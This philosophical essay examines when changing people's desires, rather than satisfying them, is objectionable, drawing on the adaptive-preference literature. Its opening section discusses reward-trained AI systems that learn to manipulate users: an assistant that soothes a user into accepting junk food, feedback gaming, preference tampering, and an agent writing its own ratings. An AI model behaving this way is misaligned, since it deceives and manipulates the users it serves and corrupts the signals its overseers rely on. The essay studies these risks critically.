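# Reshaping people's desires instead of satisfying them

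## Two ways to raise satisfaction

Satisfaction is a match between what people want and what they get. It can be raised by supplying what people want or by leading them to want something easier to supply. Most markets and public services try to supply what people want. Ascetic religion and advertising have long tried to change what people want, and how to do so became an engineering question once companies began training software to get higher ratings, more clicks and longer viewing time from its users.

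In *The Original Affluent Society*, the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that hunter-gatherers were affluent because they desired little. An affluent society, on his account, is one whose people easily satisfy their material wants, and they can do so "either by producing much or desiring little". Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their "direction of fit", because a true belief fits the world, while a desire sets a standard for the world to fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be the way the person desires it to be. That condition doesn't specify whether the world or the desire has to change. In his preface to Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), Richard Holton points out that if satisfying desires is all that matters, a fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach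 has done as well as a fox who gets them. Holton allows that changing the desire may sometimes be just as good, but it is difficult to say when.

### Wants, ratings and learning systems

A desire is a single want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), someone who desires tea will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant and keep coming back to the idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies is essential. The most widely held theory is that it is the tendency to act, so that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. A preference ranks one option over another from a particular person's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from desires because they are comparative, and from claims that one option really is better because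 they are relative to a person. A preference shift is a change in these rankings over time, whatever its cause, and an induced preference is one produced by the same system or person that goes on to satisfy it.

Companies use signals such as ratings, clicks or viewing time as stand-ins because they can't observe people's desires. "Measured satisfaction" means such a signal, which can diverge from both how a person feels and whether they got what they wanted.

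Reinforcement learning methods train software by trial and error against such a signal. A policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and a reward function scores the outcome. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total score. The horizon is the number of future steps that count towards that total, which is one for a myopic system.

In the textbook version the reward function never changes, but when the score comes from a person, it can change, and the system's own actions may change it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. In training, soothing her worries about her health produced higher satisfaction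 than endlessly encouraging her to eat vegetables, so the best policy by that measure is to soothe her and order the fast food. Alice ends up sincerely content, though her earlier self, who made the original request, might well be horrified.

### A worked example

Suppose a music service supplies one user with either a concert or a playlist in each of ten periods. The user rates each one, and the service earns the rating minus its cost, measured in the same units. The user rates concerts 10 and playlists 4. A concert costs the service 8 and a playlist costs 1. The service can also make a one-off effort at the start, costing 3, that raises the user's rating of playlists to 9 and leaves the rating of concerts at 10.

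| Plan | Total of user's ratings | Total cost | Service earns | Same supply at the original ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerts | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Playlists, no persuasion | 40 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Persuasion, then playlists | 90 | 13 | 77 | 40 |

Persuading the user first scores much higher. The service would record a success, since the average playlist rating rose from 4 to 9. But by the user's original ratings, the user received 40 out of a possible 100.

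Persuasion did not cause that gap of 60. At a cost of 8, concerts are so expensive that even a service unable to persuade anyone would supply playlists, and the user would get the same 40. Persuasion hides the shortfall by raising total ratings by 50 while the supply of music stays the same. But if a concert costs 5, concerts earn the service 50 and playlists without persuasion still earn 30, so a service that cannot persuade puts on concerts and the user gets the full 100. Playlists with persuasion still earn 77, so a service that can persuade supplies those instead. In this case, persuasion causes the user to lose 60 by the original ratings.

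The result holds for a wide range of numbers. Persuasion takes an effort of 3 and adds 5 to the margin on each playlist, or 50 over ten periods, so the service would still persuade if the effort were anything below 50. The effect could also be much smaller, since raising the playlist rating from 4 to anything above 4.3 would outweigh an effort of 3. If the effect wore off after every period and the service had to repeat the effort each time, its total would still be 50, compared with 30 if it left the user alone.

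The result reverses if concerts cost less than 2.3 each. At a cost of 2, they earn 80 and beat persuasion. Concerts also win, by 100 to 90, if the reward ignores costs, because the user still likes them slightly better. A service that sought only high ratings would have no reason to persuade this user unless it could push the rating for playlists above 10. Changing what people want can therefore increase the reward in two ways, by making their wants less costly to satisfy or by producing higher ratings than any of their original wants would.

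With the original values, the service persuades no matter how many periods it counts. Even over a single period, persuading yields 5, against 3 for a playlist and 2 for a concert. The number of periods matters when persuasion takes more effort. If that effort subtracts 12 from the total, a service that counts two periods offers playlists, which yield 6, because persuading would yield only 4. A service that counts three periods persuades, because that yields 12 and playlists would yield 9.

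The persuaded user still ranks concerts above playlists, but now ranks playlists above anything they rated between 4 and 9. If they rated a quiet evening with a book at 6, they used to prefer it to playlists and now prefer playlists.

The arithmetic also uses the original ratings as the standard without a justification for doing so, though the persuaded user would report having received 90. Carroll and colleagues point out that telling a different story about the same mathematical model can make the same influence look desirable. Here, the effort costing 3 might be a month of relentless advertising, or it might be a good introduction to recorded music, for which the user remains grateful.

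### Pleasure, deception and information

In the example, "persuasion" covers anything that raises a number from 4 to 9, including things that could do so without reshaping a desire.

A service could produce pleasure directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that makes people happy, as it was designed to do, by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and leaving them switched on. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies has published a discussion of the case. A music lover with such an implant might rate silence at 10, because the implant produces pleasure whatever the person gets. They need not have started wanting silence or stopped wanting concerts.

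Neuroscience gives some support for distinguishing pleasure from desire. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, attributes "liking", the pleasure of a reward, to a small, fragile brain circuit, and "wanting" to a larger, more robust one that runs on dopamine. Rats that repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains at first seemed to be enjoying it. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* reviews later research that interpreted the same behaviour as a sign of wanting, but not necessarily of liking. So an electrode might also create a want without any pleasure. The distinction matters for measuring satisfaction because clicks and viewing time record what people pursue, which is presumably closer to wanting than to liking.

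Deception changes what users believe they have received. The service might stream a recording and tell the user that it is live. The user still wants live music and believes they are getting it, but by the definition above the desire is unsatisfied, because the world is not as the user wants it to be. Telling the user the truth is a fair way to distinguish deception from a change in tastes. A deceived user will withdraw the high rating, while a user whose tastes have changed can know exactly what a playlist is and what it cost and still rate it 9.

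Williams and colleagues (2024) draw a similar line in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They use "feedback gaming" for behaviour that exploits flaws in how users give approval, and they think "tampering" is a better word for deeper, longer-lasting manipulation, such as changing preferences or values. They also concede that the same mathematics could describe both. The model that Carroll and colleagues use treats them alike by design, because it combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state" that determines how the person scores things. The distinction is real, but researchers need criteria from outside the mathematics to draw it.

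A system might even raise its satisfaction score without involving the user. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) analyses agents that interfere with the program computing their reward. Software that can write to the ratings database, for example, could enter a 10 without finding the user a good concert or persuading them to like a worse one.

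Information is the hardest of these to keep separate, because it does change preferences, and often should. Suppose the user learns that every concert ends after the last bus has gone. Playlists now look much better, but the user's underlying wants, music and a way home, haven't changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes models in which preferences change because beliefs do from those in which the person's basic evaluations change. The troubling kind of reshaping changes these basic evaluations, or at least changes preferences in ways that new facts don't explain.

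Influence can be harmful even when it relies only on true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real recent crashes. The paper classifies influence by whether the person is aware of it and assents to it. Someone who is aware and meaningfully assents is being persuaded, and someone who is aware but does not assent is being coerced. Manipulation probably requires that the person be unaware. The paper leaves open how much a person must know about a recommendation algorithm to count as aware of its influence. That question may matter most in practice, since few users know much about how such systems work. A satisfaction rating can't distinguish these cases, because a person may give the same 9 after good information or after a campaign of flattery.

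### Why nobody has to intend it

The system in the music example could learn to persuade the user even if nobody at the service wished the user ill or had thought of persuasion. Suppose the engineers define the reward as ratings minus costs and let a learning system try different actions. Some actions happen to make playlists more popular with the user. Those actions score well, so training makes them more frequent, and the system settles on a policy of persuading first. To learn this policy, the system doesn't need a concept of a preference, only a correlation between certain early actions and higher later scores.

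Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as planning around how its behaviour affects some objective, and they don't claim that this involves a mind. Their example is a recommender that scores well by steering people into a long video series, which viewers keep watching because of the hours they have already put in. Its builders may have asked only for engagement.

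Exploiting influence over users can be defined without reference to intent. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, compare the policy a recommender learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever differ in what they recommend, the recommender is exploiting its influence. In the music example, the service would never sacrifice anything to persuade listeners if persuasion could not work.

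A system with an incentive to change people's desires may not do so. It may have too little data to discover that persuasion raises satisfaction, or its training may stop at a policy that is good but not the best. Some systems also have too little power over people for the attempt to be worthwhile. We need evidence beyond the arithmetic to know whether deployed systems have changed what people want.

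A system can shift its users' desires by accident, but its owner may also have a motive for shifting them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised model gradually moves its users towards wants that are commercially or politically valuable to someone else, while appearing to serve the wants they already had. Users could hardly tell this from an accidental shift. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that most alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people want, treats human preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise. If this is right, that research is poorly placed to detect either kind of shift.

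Three largely independent questions remain. The first is which changes to people's wants are objectionable, since teachers, friends and good novels all change what people want, and whether the fault lies in how the new want arose or in what it is a want for. The second is whether a person whose new want is being satisfied is flourishing. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) denies that this amounts to the flourishing that comes with an informed commitment the person endorses and can still revise, but a persuaded user who reports a 9 every evening may disagree, and showing that the user is wrong requires an argument. The third is what in the way people build and reward a system causes it to produce such changes.

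## Judging a preference by how it was formed

In La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, a starving fox can't reach ripe grapes high on a trellis, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine ends by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. Elster, a philosopher and social scientist, put the fable at the head of the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* and made the fox the standard example of an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit what is available to the person. He thought such a preference deserves less weight because of how it arose. This is a process test, which judges a preference by how it was formed, whereas a content test judges it by what is preferred.

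### Elster's argument

In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), an earlier version of the chapter, Elster criticizes any theory that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy wants. People tend to adjust their wants to what they can get. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. Under such a theory, he loses nothing if someone keeps him out of the vineyard. But his indifference is a result of being kept out, so it can hardly justify keeping him out.

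This shows that the fox's not wanting the grapes can't settle whether he should get them, though it doesn't show that he should. A theory based only on wants has no other grounds for deciding.

A utilitarian could reply by adding up satisfaction, measuring each situation by the wants people have in it. Elster tries this out on the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He imagines that industrial life gave people more but made their wants grow faster still, and that a further society was possible in which more of them shared the gains. These made-up figures fit his description:

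| Total satisfaction | Pre-industrial life | Industrial life | Industrial life, gains shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pre-industrial wants | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| By industrial wants | 40 | 80 | 120 |

People rank pre-industrial life first by their old wants and last by their new ones, so a utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot recommend either way of life. A utilitarian who adds up amounts compares the 100 units of satisfaction people used to have with the 80 they have now, and must conclude that they should have stayed as they were. Elster rejects that conclusion, remarking that nobody wants to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers. He thinks the frustrated workers had gained autonomy, because their wants no longer just reflected their situation, and that autonomy must sometimes outweigh satisfaction.

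Elster cites Stouffer's *The American Soldier* (1949), which found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. He suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may have stopped wanting promotion, and that better prospects revived the want. The sociologist Robert Merton thought instead that frequent promotion had given soldiers inflated hopes. The difference matters because a utilitarian can reasonably discount frustration that rests on inflated hopes but has no grounds for discounting frustration that comes from wanting more. Elster concedes that he can't cleanly separate the two kinds of frustration, and that this leaves a gap in his argument.

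In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, Mongin (1991) raises the further difficulty that Elster's comparison requires pre-industrial people to rate a society they could hardly have imagined, as in the top row of the table.

### Three foxes

The fable conflates two cases. A fox who decides that the grapes are sour is mistaken about the grapes, and may want sweet ones as much as before. Holton notes in his preface to Elster's book that the fox might instead have stopped wanting the grapes. He would then be making no mistake. Elster's argument is mainly about this second case.

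Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, adds a fox who still thinks the grapes are sweet, but goes off to eat something else rather than stare at them and starve. His preferences haven't changed, so they haven't adapted. Enoch refines the definition with a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy. She always preferred philosophy to law, so that preference isn't adaptive. It would be adaptive if she came to prefer philosophy to composing, even supposing she could have been a great composer. Data on choices can easily mislead here, because someone who picks a playlist when there are no concerts hasn't revealed which of the two they prefer.

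Enoch also thinks the mistaken fox's problem is more than a false belief. The fox came to believe the grapes were sour because he couldn't reach them, and that is no evidence about how they taste. A false belief can therefore be part of how a preference adapts.

### Elster's taxonomy

People's wants can come to match their options in several ways, and Elster objects to only some of them. Suppose an employee misses a promotion she badly wanted. If she comes to feel that the top job isn't worth having, her preference has adapted. If she tells herself that her superiors fear her ability, she is rationalising. She has changed a belief about her situation and may want the job as much as before. If she recognises her frustration and changes her way of life to enjoy the leisure that a lesser job allows, she is engaging in character planning, which means deliberately changing one's own desires for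 reasons one accepts.

Adaptation, on Elster's account, is a drive that operates without the person's awareness. It tends to make people meeker than their circumstances require, and it usually leads them to belittle what is out of reach. Character planning tends instead to emphasize the merits of what is available. A man in a less than perfect marriage might dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or learn to appreciate the good points of the woman who accepted him. These are only tendencies, and Elster says that an observer generally has to look at how the want arose.

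Learning changes wants through experience. In an example Elster takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city but might come to like it there. Precommitment is the reverse of adaptation, because the person restricts their options to protect a want they already have. Some couples marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. Elster adds that this barrier may later sustain a preference that would otherwise have lapsed, so a case can begin as precommitment and end as adaptation.

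The remaining category is manipulation, in which other people deliberately shape someone's wants. Elster condemns it in a single sentence and spends more effort arguing that it explains less than people suppose. He thinks subjects lower their wants because they find constant frustration unbearable, and that this benefits their rulers only as a side effect.

That reasoning may not carry over to software trained on ratings. Mongin explains that Elster lets biologists explain an organ by its benefits because natural selection links those benefits to the organ's existence, but distrusts such explanations in social science because they usually lack a comparable mechanism. Training by reward is such a mechanism. If a music service learns to promote playlists because doing so raised its score, the benefit to the service explains why its users' tastes changed.

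In Elster's scheme, the user whose playlist rating rose from 4 to 9 doesn't have an adaptive preference in the strict sense, because the change didn't start with the user. The change looks like learning if the service gave the user a good introduction to recorded music, and like manipulation if it advertised relentlessly for a month.

### Putting the options back

Elster distinguishes learning from resignation by asking what happens when the old options return. If the labourer moves back to the countryside and soon prefers it again, he had merely got used to the city. If he still prefers the city, he has probably learned something about it, because he would keep that knowledge after moving. Elster doesn't offer this as a definition. He points out that an addiction can be irreversible even though the addict has learned nothing, and that people can lose a preference they acquired by learning.

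The exceptions are hard to limit. Mongin imagines a farmer who once worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the land. He may be an informed judge of both lives or hooked on one of them, and an outside observer couldn't tell which.

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* describes Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and coerced her into relentless tennis practice as a child. Now an adult and free of them, she still loves the game. By the reversal test, her preference counts as learned because it has outlasted the coercion. That seems right, and Breakey thinks stopping her from playing would do her real harm. But another child, whose parents had broken her will so thoroughly that she could no longer imagine doing anything else, would pass the test for the same reason.

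The same is true of the music service. If the effects of its effort wore off after every period, the user's rating would fall back to 4 once concerts returned and the promotion stopped, and the test would detect the change. If the effects were permanent, the test would count the change as learning. The longer a persuader's effects last, the less likely this test is to detect them.

The test also doesn't apply when a person's satisfaction adapts but their preference doesn't. Enoch cites Peter Railton's report that people with permanent colostomies have higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than people with temporary ones, yet would still prefer to live without one. Someone who looked only at their measured satisfaction might wrongly infer from its rise that their preference had changed.

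Elster also tentatively proposes that when someone's options change, a preference may become indifference and indifference may become a preference, but someone who strictly prefers x to y should not come to strictly prefer y to x. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. In another of Elster's examples, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he would rather be a guard than a free man, and he ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

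Mongin notices that the Industrial Revolution breaks this rule. People who had ranked pre-industrial life above industrial life reversed that ranking, yet Elster presents this change as a gain in autonomy. The change does satisfy another of Elster's criteria, that wants are more likely to be autonomous when people can't get what they most want. His signs of autonomy can therefore conflict, and he admits that he has no definition of autonomy to decide between them.

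### Coherence, concealment and endorsement

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that Elster's argument is circular. Elster says adaptive preferences are bad because they lack autonomy, but he treats as autonomous whatever preferences remain once he has set aside those with bad origins. Other philosophers have tried to say directly what is wrong with adaptive preferences.

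Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox in the fable turns against these particular grapes, but he is still hungry and still likes sweet fruit, which were his reasons for wanting them. A person who plans their character changes such reasons along with the preference.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), which builds on Bovens, gives a more everyday example. A driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. If she can't get the efficient car, it is sensible for her to buy the elegant one, but not to conclude that fuel efficiency matters less than she thought, because her commute is still just as long.

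This objection wouldn't apply to a fox whose resentment spread, without his noticing, until he had lost his taste for everything sweet. His preferences would then be coherent, but only because the process Elster objected to had gone further. Colburn, following David Zimmerman, makes a related complaint that Bovens overlooks some kinds of adaptation by concentrating on the content of preferences. Coherence isn't a fact about the process, since one person could reach a set of preferences by reflection and another could reach the same set by resentment.

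Colburn objects to preferences formed by covert influence, which he thinks undermines autonomy. He takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. An influence is covert, in his sense, if it can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. In an example he takes from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience come out wanting ice cream for what seem to them the ordinary reasons. The fox who thinks the grapes are sour is in a similar position, since he couldn't go on thinking so if he knew that his only ground was that he couldn't reach them. By this test, an influence that merely happens to be unconscious doesn't undermine autonomy. Hunger, for example, arises without a decision but persists after people learn what caused it.

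Bruckner (2011) replies in *Colburn on Covert Influences* that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with such preferences. Someone in the audience might learn about the hidden frames and want the ice cream anyway. What first caused a want may not be what sustains it, and a cause isn't a justification. Colburn had considered such a person, and held that the explanation of their preference changes once they know about the frames. But then reading a notice about the frames in the foyer would turn the same want from defective to acceptable, which suggests that the hidden cause wasn't what mattered most.

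Other cases are troubling even though nothing is hidden. A person with very few options might consciously try to get rid of every desire that causes them pain. Colburn mentions Zimmerman's worry that such "self-abnegation" is hard to distinguish from character planning.

In an earlier defence of adaptive preferences, Bruckner proposes that a preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. As Breakey explains it, the person needn't have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as they could autonomously retain it. In his reply to Colburn, Bruckner adds that the person must reflect on how the preference arose as well as on what they prefer. Amy can do both, because she knows what her parents did and has good reasons for playing tennis now.

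The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a difficult case, a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If she reflected on her wish to be obedient, she would probably endorse it, but her upbringing would have produced that endorsement too. Friedman suggests that she might be more autonomous if she acted on her dislike of washing dishes and tried to revise her ideal of obedience.

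### A persuader who knows the tests

Bovens, Colburn and Bruckner mostly have in mind people who adjust to their circumstances without anyone steering them. The situation is different when a skilled outside party wants the new preference to meet the three writers' conditions. For example, a regulator might let the music service count a user's 9 for playlists only if the preference behind it meets one of those conditions.

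If a preference must cohere with the user's other preferences, the service has to do more persuading. A user who has come to like playlists but still enjoys crowds, late nights and watching musicians play has reasons to prefer concerts. The service can change those preferences too, until the user treasures quiet evenings and finds crowds tiresome. The preferences then fit together, but the service has changed four of them instead of one.

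Colburn's condition would bar the service from using hidden frames, or anything else that stops working once the user knows about it. The service could still use methods that work when disclosed, and could announce in large type that it promotes playlists because they are cheap. If the rating then stayed at 9, the influence would not be covert. Colburn needn't conclude that this user is autonomous, because he treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

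In a footnote, Colburn considers a harder case, in which someone who has failed to change their own character hires a master of covert persuasion to do it for them. He allows that this can be character planning, since the decision to hire is open even though the methods are hidden. A user could hire the music service on the same terms, but the service would then have a motive to influence that decision.

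Endorsement may be the easiest to produce, because whatever makes users like playlists may also make them glad that they do. Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well and ended up content with fast food, would presumably endorse her contentment. Bruckner's requirement that she also reflect on how it came about helps only if the assistant has not changed her standards for judging influence. Consulting the earlier Alice instead may be unreliable too. The young Amy might well have sworn never to touch a racket again, and she would have been wrong about what the adult Amy has reason to value.

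A newer process test would be harder for a persuader to satisfy. Enoch argues that adaptive preferences lack full autonomy when injustice has shaped them. His example is a woman in a community where wives go hungry so that their husbands can eat more than they need. She may sincerely prefer this arrangement, and her preferences may be coherent, but neither fact changes what caused them, and a persuader couldn't change it afterwards by giving her better reasons. The philosopher Serene Khader objects to explaining what is wrong with adaptive preferences in terms of autonomy at all.

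Amy's love of tennis has an unjust cause but still seems to be her own, so it would be an awkward case if the test applied to every preference with an unjust cause. The test also depends on a theory of justice. Applying it to the music service means deciding whether a company wrongs its users by steering them towards what is cheap to supply, and a complete history of how the rating rose from 4 to 9 wouldn't answer that.

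## Judging a preference by what it is for

Philosophers and economists who write about poverty developed most content tests, because very poor people sometimes say they are satisfied with conditions nobody should have to live in.

### Contentment as evidence

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, cites figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. Only 2.5% of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5% of widowers, although malnutrition was more common among the widows. The women were used to giving up food for their husbands and children and expected little. A health service that relied on these answers would have treated the men first. Amartya Sen used the figures to argue against distributing resources according to how satisfied people say they are.

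Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but who is satisfied with his lot because of religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen can't believe this man is doing well. People with no hope of anything better learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their pleasure is a poor guide to how well they live. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but not that it is the only valuable thing.

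Desires aren't a much better guide, because it takes some confidence to have them. Sen writes that downtrodden people "lack the courage to desire" what luckier people readily want. Someone who doesn't desire an education may still value one but have given up hope of getting it. Sen sees nothing odd in a person saying they still value something but have learnt to be happy without it. So the widows' answers needn't mean they had stopped caring about their health.

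Satisfaction can also mislead when preferences haven't changed. Sen points out that someone might always rank goods in the same order, yet get more satisfaction from all of them at one time than at another. Suppose a labourer rates a full meal 6 and thin soup 2, and after years of sermons about gratitude he rates them 9 and 7. He still prefers the meal, but he now rates soup higher than he used to rate the meal, so an employer who replaced the meal with soup could report an improvement.

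Sen would rather look at how people live than at whether their desires are satisfied. Counting what they own isn't enough either, since a man with a parasitic disease may eat more than his neighbour and still be worse nourished. Sen calls living conditions such as being well nourished "functionings", and the ability to achieve them "capabilities".

### Nussbaum's list

Sen's argument shows that contentment can hide deprivation, but not which losses matter most. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who also works on capabilities, tries to specify them. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she describes women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to demand better. She also describes Jayamma, who hauled bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work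 than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't protest or spend time wishing for another life. Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her.

Nussbaum thinks it can be good for people to adjust their desires to what is possible. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird avoids a lifetime of frustration, and it is often good when adults give up hope of being the best opera singer in the world. They may well do so without noticing, so Elster's emphasis on unconscious processes doesn't distinguish them from Jayamma. Nussbaum thinks the difference is that Jayamma has a right to expect better treatment, and that explaining why requires a theory of justice and of the most important goods.

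Her standard is a list of central capabilities, which includes being able to live to a normal age, have good health, be safe from assault, plan one's own life, form emotional attachments, play, and live with concern for animals and plants. In deciding social policy, she deliberately gives weight to a habitual preference for having something on the list, but none to an equally habitual preference for going without it.

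Nussbaum defends the rule with the example of SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, which has educational videos that encourage women to think about their options. Nobody would call the videos progress if they taught women to hide in the house all day or to believe they were made for physical abuse. She argues that we approve of the videos because we already think self-respect and economic independence are good.

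This rule would be harder for a persuader to get round than the process tests. The music service could make a preference coherent, disclose its methods and win the user's endorsement, but none of that would change what the preference is for. If Alice's assistant ruins her health, her contentment does not excuse it. But nothing on the list depends on whether someone prefers concerts or playlists. Nussbaum presents the list as a basis for a decent social minimum, and a company could shift many tastes without pushing anyone below that minimum.

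The rule can also be accused of paternalism. Nussbaum admits that the list contains things many women haven't wanted for themselves. Her main answer is that governments should secure capabilities and let people decide whether to use them. On this view, someone may fast for religious reasons as long as food is available to them.

### Khader's account

In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) agrees that we need a theory of the good to identify adaptive preferences, and argues that theories based on autonomy pick out the wrong preferences and give public institutions poor guidance. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may have thought hard about it, and she may be right that she will depend on them later. Plenty of comfortable people have never examined their preferences. Calling the widow's preference non-autonomous also locates the problem in her mind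 rather than in the shortage of food.

Some of these reasons are practical. It may be insulting or unhelpful to tell a woman that she lacks autonomy, but that doesn't show that she has it.

In a later book, Khader defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and that we believe they might be persuaded to change if they examined it and lived in better conditions. So a rich man who wrecks his health for fun doesn't have an adaptive preference. Khader avoids saying that bad conditions cause these preferences, because she doesn't want to portray the people who hold them as mere victims.

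She also argues that such people still want what is good for them in some parts of their lives, even if not in others. A woman who accepts that she should eat last might insist on keeping her own earnings, and an outsider who wants to help can build on that.

Khader wants outsiders to begin with only a vague and minimal idea of flourishing, one that people from different cultures could accept, and to work out the details with the people concerned. She warns outsiders against three mistakes. They may assume that a choice between bad options shows what the person wants most. They may treat flourishing as a single quantity and so miss that someone has given up one part of it to protect another. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one. Talking to the people concerned should help with all three, since those people usually know what their alternatives were.

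Deliberation also influences people, though, and the third part of the definition relies on its power to change their minds. A skilled persuader might talk almost anyone out of almost anything. People are protected here because, unlike the music service's users, they help to decide the aims and methods of any intervention. Khader concedes that her approach has difficulty with people who don't want to flourish, even in the minimal sense.

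### Disability

Disabled people have particular reason to worry about outsiders who judge the content of their preferences. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) objects to how the capability approach would treat them. As Begon presents the argument, the approach treats a physical disability as the lack of at least one basic good, such as bodily health. A disabled person who prefers their life as it is would therefore prefer something worse than they should, and Nussbaum would have to dismiss the preference as a way of coping with tragedy. Barnes, however, believes the many disabled people who say they flourish.

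People have often been confident and wrong about which lives are worse. *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (Marsh, 2019) quotes Barnes's remark that most people in the 1950s thought it was common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. *Adaptive preferences in medicine* recommends that we stop evaluating patients' preferences in isolation and consider how patients and their surroundings shaped each other long before they met a doctor.

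Begon notes that Nussbaum's method also seems circular. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will agree on the list after reflection, but she wants to consult only people whose preferences are reliable, and a preference is reliable only if it favours what is on the list. Some asexual people regard the opportunity for sexual satisfaction as unimportant and think they flourish without it, so Nussbaum must either take that opportunity off the list or discount their opinion. A celibate monk doesn't raise this problem, because he may value the opportunity and choose to forgo it.

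Begon's solution is to distinguish two meanings of "adaptive". A preference may be a bad guide to what is good for a person, or to what society owes them. The mother who feeds her children first may be acting rationally and in her own best interests as she sees them, but it doesn't follow that she is entitled to less medical care than a man who eats properly. A government can leave her preference out of its calculations without thinking her irrational. Begon thinks the same reasoning can justify setting aside some disabled people's preferences, though it usually doesn't. This makes the exclusion less insulting, but those affected still lose their say in what belongs on the list.

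We can respect an adapted life without approving of what produced it. In another paper from 2009, Barnes argues that disabled people are a legitimate minority group, and that her view doesn't imply it is permissible to cause disability or withhold treatment for it. Similarly, a user might live very well with playlists and still have a complaint against the company that changed their tastes.

### Respect for people who disagree

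Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, takes the charge of paternalism further. She argues that the state owes people two kinds of respect. It must let them live by their own convictions and treat them as authorities on their own good. Nussbaum's emphasis on capabilities secures the first, because nobody has to use a capability. But a state that endorses a list of what makes a life fully human tells citizens who reject an item that they are wrong about their own lives.

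Nussbaum came to share this concern and began to present the list as a political agreement that people with very different ideas of a good life could all accept. Terlazzo doubts that this works, because having a capability takes more than opportunity. A child with books nearby can't read them until she has learned how, and Nussbaum calls this learned ability an internal capability. For some items on the list, the internal capability seems to include valuing the item itself. Someone raised to think only of their own interests can't really care for others, even with every opportunity. If so, people must already value such an item before they are free to turn it down.

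If only deprivation can make a preference adaptive, the people who lose most are those who were deprived. Suppose two women both believe that girls shouldn't go to school, but only one had the chance to go herself. The educated woman counts as an authority on her own good. The other doesn't, and she can't become one without changing her mind, even if she later gets an education and thinks the question through.

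Terlazzo suggests that adaptive preferences are those that people would be very unlikely to want if they reflected on them in better circumstances. She later developed an "indirectly substantive" account, which sets requirements for the options a person has, not for the one they end up preferring. A list like Nussbaum's remains useful as a guide to the opportunities people need to work out what they want. If the second woman keeps her view after years of real access to education, it is as much her own as the first woman's.

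This resembles Elster's idea of putting the old options back, and it probably has the same weakness, because some effects of deprivation are permanent. Terlazzo accepts that risk to avoid telling people that their considered convictions could never be their own.

### The best of bad options

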